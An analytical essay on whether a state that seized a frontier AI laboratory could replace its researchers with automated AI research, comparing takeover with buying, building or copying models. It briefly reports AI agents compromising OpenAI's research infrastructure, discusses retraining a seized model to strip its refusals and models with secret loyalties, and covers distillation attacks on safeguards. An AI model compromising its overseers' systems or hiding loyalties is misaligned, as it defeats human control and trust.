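Researchers can frustrate a takeover by leaving or holding back only as long as the laboratory needs them. AI systems already do part of their work. If the systems came to do nearly all of it, a state might need only the weights, the code and enough chips, and it would matter much less what the staff thought. This is a serious objection to the idea that staff can block a takeover, and it needs four premises:

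1. AI systems can do the research that keeps a laboratory at the frontier, including deciding what to try.
2. The taker gets those systems and enough chips to run them.
3. The systems do the work that the taker wants.
4. The taker can tell whether the work is good and keep the systems under control.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a more general version of the argument. Even dictators have needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to carry out policies, and such people have sometimes stopped a seizure of power by refusing. A leader who could replace them with AI systems would not need their cooperation. The paper is about coups, but laboratory staff have the same kind of power. OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, because the company could not run without them. The threat would have worried the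 board much less if AI agents had been doing their jobs.

AI could automate research gradually, and three thresholds matter for a takeover. At the assistance threshold, AI raises each researcher's output, but the laboratory still needs experienced people in every speciality. At the small-team threshold, perhaps ten or twenty experts can keep advancing frontier research while AI does the rest of the work. At the no-experts threshold, the research continues without any willing expert.

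### How much research AI does now

Most of the figures come from the laboratories themselves. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development. The share had been under 1 per cent in February. *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" this work under human supervision and that Anthropic rated none of it as fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

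In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

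OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimates that by October agents working alone were completing 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the rise may have come from staff changing which tasks they gave to agents.

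The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. A state that moved a seized model to different chips would have to rewrite this kind of code early on, so the agents would be least reliable when the state had the fewest people to help them.

Agents may be more useful for teaching replacement staff. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that agents can now give researchers some of the know-how they once had to get from colleagues.

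### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing the company's researchers. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers in its benchmark analysis, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times.

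Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing that evidence could give others a roadmap for going faster.

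Anthropic staff using its best internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right, something else, such as waiting for training runs or deciding what to do next, must have kept the laboratory's progress to about double. But they may have overestimated their productivity.

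Laboratories have clearly reached the assistance threshold. METR's staff learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with fully autonomous work contributing less, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

AI that only assists researchers does little to protect a state from the loss of a seized laboratory's staff. Suppose a laboratory's pace is its researchers' effort multiplied by a factor for AI, and that AI has doubled the pace from 1 to 2. If a takeover halves that effort, the pace falls back to 1, while rivals with the same tools continue at 2. Without AI, the pace would have fallen from 1 to 0.5, while rivals continued at 1. The laboratory loses half its pace in both cases, but with AI it falls behind its rivals twice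 as fast. The state gains a faster laboratory if it keeps the staff, but if they leave, AI mainly offers some help with training replacements.

### Whether a small team would be enough

A laboratory that cut its research staff from 200 to 20 would have to automate 90 per cent of the work people now do to keep up its pace. By Amdahl's law, if AI instantly did three-quarters of the work, the same people could go at most four times as fast, because they would still have to do the remaining quarter. The Decoder reported that by June Anthropic had already found human code review to be a new bottleneck. The company still thought it possible that 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or more.

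OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. By that estimate, 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without them. Agents might therefore offset the loss of two-fifths of a laboratory's researchers after a takeover, but the government couldn't choose who left, and its rivals would have agents and all their staff.

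The people who left might also be the ones with the ideas. OpenAI's specialists said people had come up with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language account of the November report. Those who worked on safety or the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Some who worked on the first stage had developed ideas with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

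*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement directly. The researchers gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and further credit for computing. The people who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

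The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the authors did and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research, and finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

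Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures, so the choice of model and software probably does not explain them.

A laboratory's research may also be easier to automate than research for a conference paper. The goal is a better model, benchmarks can partly measure progress towards it, and agents do much better when they can repeatedly test their work against a score. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving the training of small language models. An agent with poor judgement might still make progress by trying thousands of variations, if it had enough chips.

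Laboratories therefore probably haven't reached the small-team threshold, though they may be approaching it. No laboratory has yet lost most of its researchers and still kept pace, which would be the clearest evidence that the threshold had been reached. If laboratories reach it, a state that took one over could manage with ten or twenty cooperative experts instead of a hundred or more. A home government could probably find that many among people who supported its aims, and a foreign state such as China might bring its own.

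### How close laboratories are to needing no experts

One of Anthropic's announcements in November could easily give the impression that AI had already replaced its researchers. The company's safety policy has a threshold for automated research, which is met if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

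On 10 November Anthropic announced in a share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all its researchers. The announcement was about the pace of progress, so it does not show that a state could run the laboratory without its researchers.

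Forecasts differ on how long this will remain true. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though one that would work under human supervision. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. METR found no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, although it changed its view of particular bottlenecks several times as it learned more. An extrapolation from February to August 2026 covers only six months, and the remaining tasks may be harder to automate than the earlier ones.

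At the no-experts threshold, a foreign state could make a progress gain even if every researcher had fled, provided it had the weights, the code and the large amount of computing power the agents would need. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. For 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year, that comes to $600 million at the median rate and $5.75 billion at $23,000 a day, excluding training runs. A government that could afford to run Anthropic could afford this. But a state using Huawei's next chip instead of Nvidia's newest would, on paper, need about 25 times as many chips to get the same work from its agents.

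The state would also have to supervise the agents. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, later restored it with strict limits, and paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. Automation had also given some of its experts more to do. Between January and September, the working time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, rose by 77 per cent. jhallard expects senior alignment researchers to be among the first to leave a coerced laboratory, so the state might lose the people best able to control its agents.

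### A seized model that refuses

A model that can do the research might still refuse some of what the state asks. In jhallard's fictional account, the government gets Anthropic's newest model without the old contract limits, but the model refuses to sort intercepted messages that might come from domestic surveillance or to help with work that could lead to automated killing. Changing the contract does not remove these refusals, because Anthropic trained them into the weights.

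A state that had taken the weights could train the model further to remove its refusals. The work takes skill, and the people who know most about how the developer trained the refusals may be the ones who object to removing them. The attempt could also fail without anyone noticing at first. The model might still refuse in a situation nobody had tested, or become less capable or less reliable at other work. Refusals are probably only a moderate obstacle for a state with good engineers, since anyone who holds the weights can change far more than a customer can. They would be a more serious obstacle for a state that had seized the laboratory because it thought it no longer needed experts.

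A model trained to refuse military uses might still do ordinary AI research. But if the state wanted a successor without those limits, the model might refuse to help build it, and the state would need human researchers again.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models not to assist with coups, which could make the models refuse more often when a state that had seized a laboratory wanted them to obey. They also warn about secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve everyone. The state could not easily rule out such loyalties, and it would have to trust either the model or the people who had trained it.

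### The bargaining power of a smaller staff

Automation would make the remaining staff cheaper to keep. Paying 20 people $50 million a year each would cost $1 billion, a small part of the roughly $47 billion it would cost to run Anthropic without customers. Officials would also have fewer people to watch or threaten. jhallard thinks a laboratory run by 15 executives overseeing automated research would look much like a defence contractor, which the US government has decades of experience managing.

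But losing any of those few people would do more harm. Suppose a laboratory depends on ten specialists, each the only expert in their field, and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing at least one is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the state keeps two people in each field, the chance of losing both people in at least one field is about 2.5 per cent. Ten more salaries would be a cheap way to reduce the risk, but people who object to a takeover may well leave together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do, and a second expert would then give less protection.

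Automated research could also let a hostile insider do more damage. By mid-October, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 16 agents at once, so one person's bad instruction could spoil far more work. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. A state that took over the company could use those records to monitor staff. This would make sabotage easier to catch, but it would be no easier to tell when staff were withholding ideas.

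jhallard suggests that a government might do better to wait until automation has made the researchers less necessary, then take control by replacing a few executives. He calls this "nationalization by patience", and thinks political pressure makes governments more likely to act too soon. A government that waited would also give the laboratory's managers time to prepare, and researchers who opposed a takeover would have a reason to resist or leave while the laboratory still needed them.

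## Takeover compared with buying, building and copying

Even if a state got a laboratory's staff, chips and money, it might make no more progress than it would by buying, building or copying, because those options would keep improving while the laboratory adjusted to its new managers.

### How long a gain lasts

Capability can be measured in months of progress at the pace the frontier was moving before the takeover. Then:

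gain after *t* months = *L* + (*r* − *s*)*t*

*L* is the number of months by which the state's best alternative trails the laboratory on the day of the takeover. *r* is the post-takeover pace, the laboratory's rate of progress after the takeover as a fraction of the old frontier pace, and *s* is the alternative's pace on the same scale. After *t* months, the laboratory has advanced by *rt* and the alternative by *st*, so the laboratory's lead is *L* + (*r* − *s*)*t* months. If *r* is less than *s*, the gain from the takeover runs out after *L*/(*s* − *r*) months.

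Suppose the alternative is a free open-weight model, and open models improve as fast as the frontier used to (*s* = 1). Open models trail the frontier by four months on Epoch AI's more lenient estimate, or six on its stricter one. The values of *r* below are illustrative, because nobody has measured a frontier laboratory's pace after a takeover.

| After the takeover | *r* | Gain ends if *L* = 4 | Gain ends if *L* = 6 |
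|---|---|---|---|
| Research stops | 0 | 4 months | 6 months |
| Most progress is lost | 0.3 | 5.7 months | 8.6 months |
| A fifth of progress is lost | 0.8 | 20 months | 30 months |

Keeping a badly damaged laboratory going adds little to the gain. If *L* is 4, raising *r* from 0 to 0.3 adds less than two months, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 adds more than 14. With the same *L*, the laboratory would have to keep about 83 per cent of its old pace to stay ahead for two years. The lead also shrinks steadily during this time, so it averages only half of *L*.

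A home government that can already buy the best model has an *L* of zero, so it gains only if the takeover makes the laboratory faster than the suppliers it could have used instead. Pooling several companies' chips might do that. But if research stops for three months during the reorganisation and then runs 20 per cent faster than before, the laboratory falls three months behind and makes up only a fifth of a month every month. It would not catch up until a year and a half after the takeover.

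The formula measures the number of months but does not account for how a state uses them. A few weeks may be enough to break into foreign networks, and a state about to start a war it expects to be short might care only about the first four months.

*L* may also be larger than benchmark averages suggest, especially for cyber operations. If open-weight developers learn partly from the seized laboratory's models, closing it to customers would slow them down and lower *s*. With *L* at 4 and *r* at 0.3, lowering *s* from 1 to 0.9 would extend the gain from 5.7 months to 6.7.

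### Soviet copies of the bomb and the B-29

The Soviet atomic project received better stolen information than most copiers do. Igor Kurchatov began reading intelligence reports on the British and American work in early 1943, and they drew his attention to plutonium as a bomb material. The Los Alamos physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall later described how the American plutonium bomb worked. Lavrenty Beria showed the reports to only a few people and used them partly to check what his own scientists told him, so the theft also helped him monitor their research.

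The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. If so, espionage saved it two or three years. It could not save more because stolen reports were of little help in obtaining uranium or building reactors. Soviet physicists had their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than the American one, but in 1949 they tested a copy of the American bomb because they knew it would work. They tested their own design in 1951.

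The Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber from three that made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944. It was not yet at war with Japan, and it kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev to produce a copy within two years. His engineers took one apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. They had to measure every part, identify alloys that Soviet factories did not make, and replace sheet metal rolled in fractions of an inch with the nearest metric thickness.

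The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew in May 1947, nearly five years after the original. Soviet factories built more than 800 and learned a good deal about materials and electronics from the work. The Tu-4 also gave the Soviet Union an aircraft that could carry its first atomic bombs. But Tupolev had to put aside a heavy bomber of his own, and by the end of 1947 the Americans were flying the B-47 jet bomber.

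Copying a model's weights is much easier than copying a bomber, since a thief with access can duplicate the file exactly and run it as soon as he has the hardware. Reproducing the way a laboratory made its model is more like building the Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, because the copier would have to find substitutes for the laboratory's data and chips while the laboratory worked on something newer.

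### East German industrial espionage

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, measured what East Germany's whole economy gained from theft. They compared the flow of information from East German informants in the West between 1970 and 1989 with the gap between East and West German total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. Espionage significantly narrowed the gap. Without it, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, a ratio of 50 per cent would have been about 43 per cent.

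That is a good result for a few thousand informants, but it took 20 years and still left East Germany far behind. Most of the benefit came from a relatively small number of high-quality pieces of information. The gains were largest in sectors where, according to BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, East Germany was technologically "not too far behind" West Germany. A state apparently gets the most from stolen technology if it is behind but has people good enough to use it, which fits China's AI companies better than a country with no laboratory.

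Higher productivity does not mean that East German research had improved. The historian Kristie Macrakis argued in *Seduced by Secrets* (2008) that reliance on stolen technology, and the secrecy around it, held back East Germany's own innovation. Engineers who copy spend their time working out what somebody else did, and usually end up with a product that the other side is about to replace. The planned economy and Western export controls also held East Germany back, so espionage was at most one reason for its lag.

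### Training on rivals' outputs

Training on a rival's outputs, or distillation, lets a company copy some of the rival's capability without stealing files. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported that in February 2026 OpenAI warned a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American laboratories. Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

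Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described much larger campaigns. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot AI. Alibaba's total alone was over nine times the February total for three companies. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

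In July, China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusations, saying that they lacked evidence and applied a double standard because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation "a common practice" and threatened countermeasures. American laboratories are also accused of training their models on other people's data without permission, which may make them hypocritical but doesn't affect whether distillation works.

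After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence that it was a copy, and some stressed its technical innovations. OpenAI later said it had traced a core group of the people trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning to Moonshot. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI said the attempts began on 1 July and intensified later that month, with up to 16,000 requests using one technique on 24 and 25 July. The requests on those two days came after Kimi K3's release, so they could only have helped a later model.

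Outsiders cannot check most of these figures. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and was preparing to sell shares, but it has the account records, which its critics do not. Even if all its counts are right, they measure how much the companies copied, not how much their models improved. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies inferred from the scale of the distillation that it was central to the companies' strategy. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board until 2023, was more cautious in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She said that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training but cannot reproduce a model wholesale, and she thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up.

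ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that this would slow its progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). The company evidently expected copying to help. But it remained one of China's leading AI developers without it, so copying can hardly have been essential.

A copier can distil only the models it can access. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it does not sell to the public. It also said that Zhipu stopped trying to extract cyber skills from Fable and switched to an older Claude model and one from another American laboratory, because their safeguards were weaker. In October Anthropic claimed that new safeguards had left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data to collect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.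 If such measures work, and laboratories keep more of their best models private, copying will become a poorer substitute for a takeover. If copiers lagged by nine months instead of four, a seized laboratory working at 30 per cent of its old pace would stay ahead of them for almost 13 months.

### Buying from a willing supplier

Buying a laboratory's services is much cheaper than taking it over. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. When Anthropic listed its shares, it alone was worth about 2,500 times the combined maximum of $800 million. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year, presumably hoping to charge more later.

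A contract also leaves the staff, customers and investors in place, so the government benefits from whatever the laboratory does next. If the government worries that a supplier might cut it off, it can insist on holding the weights on its own servers for a fixed period, and it can keep more than one supplier. The Pentagon was able to turn to other suppliers when it fell out with Anthropic. A government can't easily buy the right to decide how the supplier trains its next model. It could pay for a special version, but the supplier could refuse the work.

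Foreign buyers have a less secure supply, because the seller's government can interrupt it. The US export controls of June 2026 could have raised *L* overnight from zero to several months for an ally that relied on Anthropic's newest models. But few allies could respond by taking over an American laboratory, especially during a trade dispute with Washington. They could more easily keep an open-weight model ready or fund a laboratory at home.

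### Building a laboratory

The record of Elon Musk's company xAI is encouraging for a state that wants to build. Musk announced the company in July 2023, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, which scored close to the best models then available. xAI had a very large data centre and experienced researchers who had chosen to join. Abu Dhabi's government also had some early success. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then among the best open-weight models, in September 2023, but the institute's later models were mostly much smaller and did not compete with the best models.

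A state that starts from nothing should therefore expect to spend well over a year catching up, and may then fall behind again. In the meantime, if it has enough chips, it can run open-weight models, so its *L* is no larger than their lag. This weakens the case for a takeover by the states that seem to need one most. A country without experienced researchers has little chance of keeping a seized laboratory near its old pace. China could probably do better, but it has less to gain because it already has good laboratories.

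### When a state would still choose takeover

A takeover makes more sense if nobody will sell to the state. Every leading laboratory might refuse the same military use, or their governments might forbid them to supply a hostile country. But a sales ban does not stop all access. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought he was using Moonshot's own model, Kimi, to analyse camera footage of one person. A state that wanted more reliable access could use intermediaries, which would be much less risky than seizing a laboratory.

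The case would be stronger if there were also no usable open-weight model. This could happen if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, or if a government did not trust weights from a rival country. In the extreme case, the alternative would not improve at all, so *s* would be zero. The state's gain would then grow over time even if the laboratory were badly run. With *L* at 4 and *r* at 0.3, the state would be 7.6 months ahead of its alternative after a year, although it would still be falling behind the rest of the world.

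A state might also want to deny a laboratory to someone else. In March 1945 American bombers destroyed the Auergesellschaft's uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, in an area that Soviet troops were about to occupy. General Groves had asked for the raid to keep the plant from the Soviet Union. The Soviets still got Nikolaus Riehl and the uranium they found elsewhere in Germany.

Denying a rival an AI laboratory would also be difficult, because the rival could turn to other suppliers. If China forced Anthropic to close while OpenAI and Google were equally advanced, the Pentagon would lose very little capability. A home government that wanted to keep a model from foreigners could restrict exports without taking charge of the research. Denial would be more valuable if the laboratory had a long lead and no close competitor, but a foreign state could then sabotage the laboratory without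 keeping its researchers or paying for their chips.
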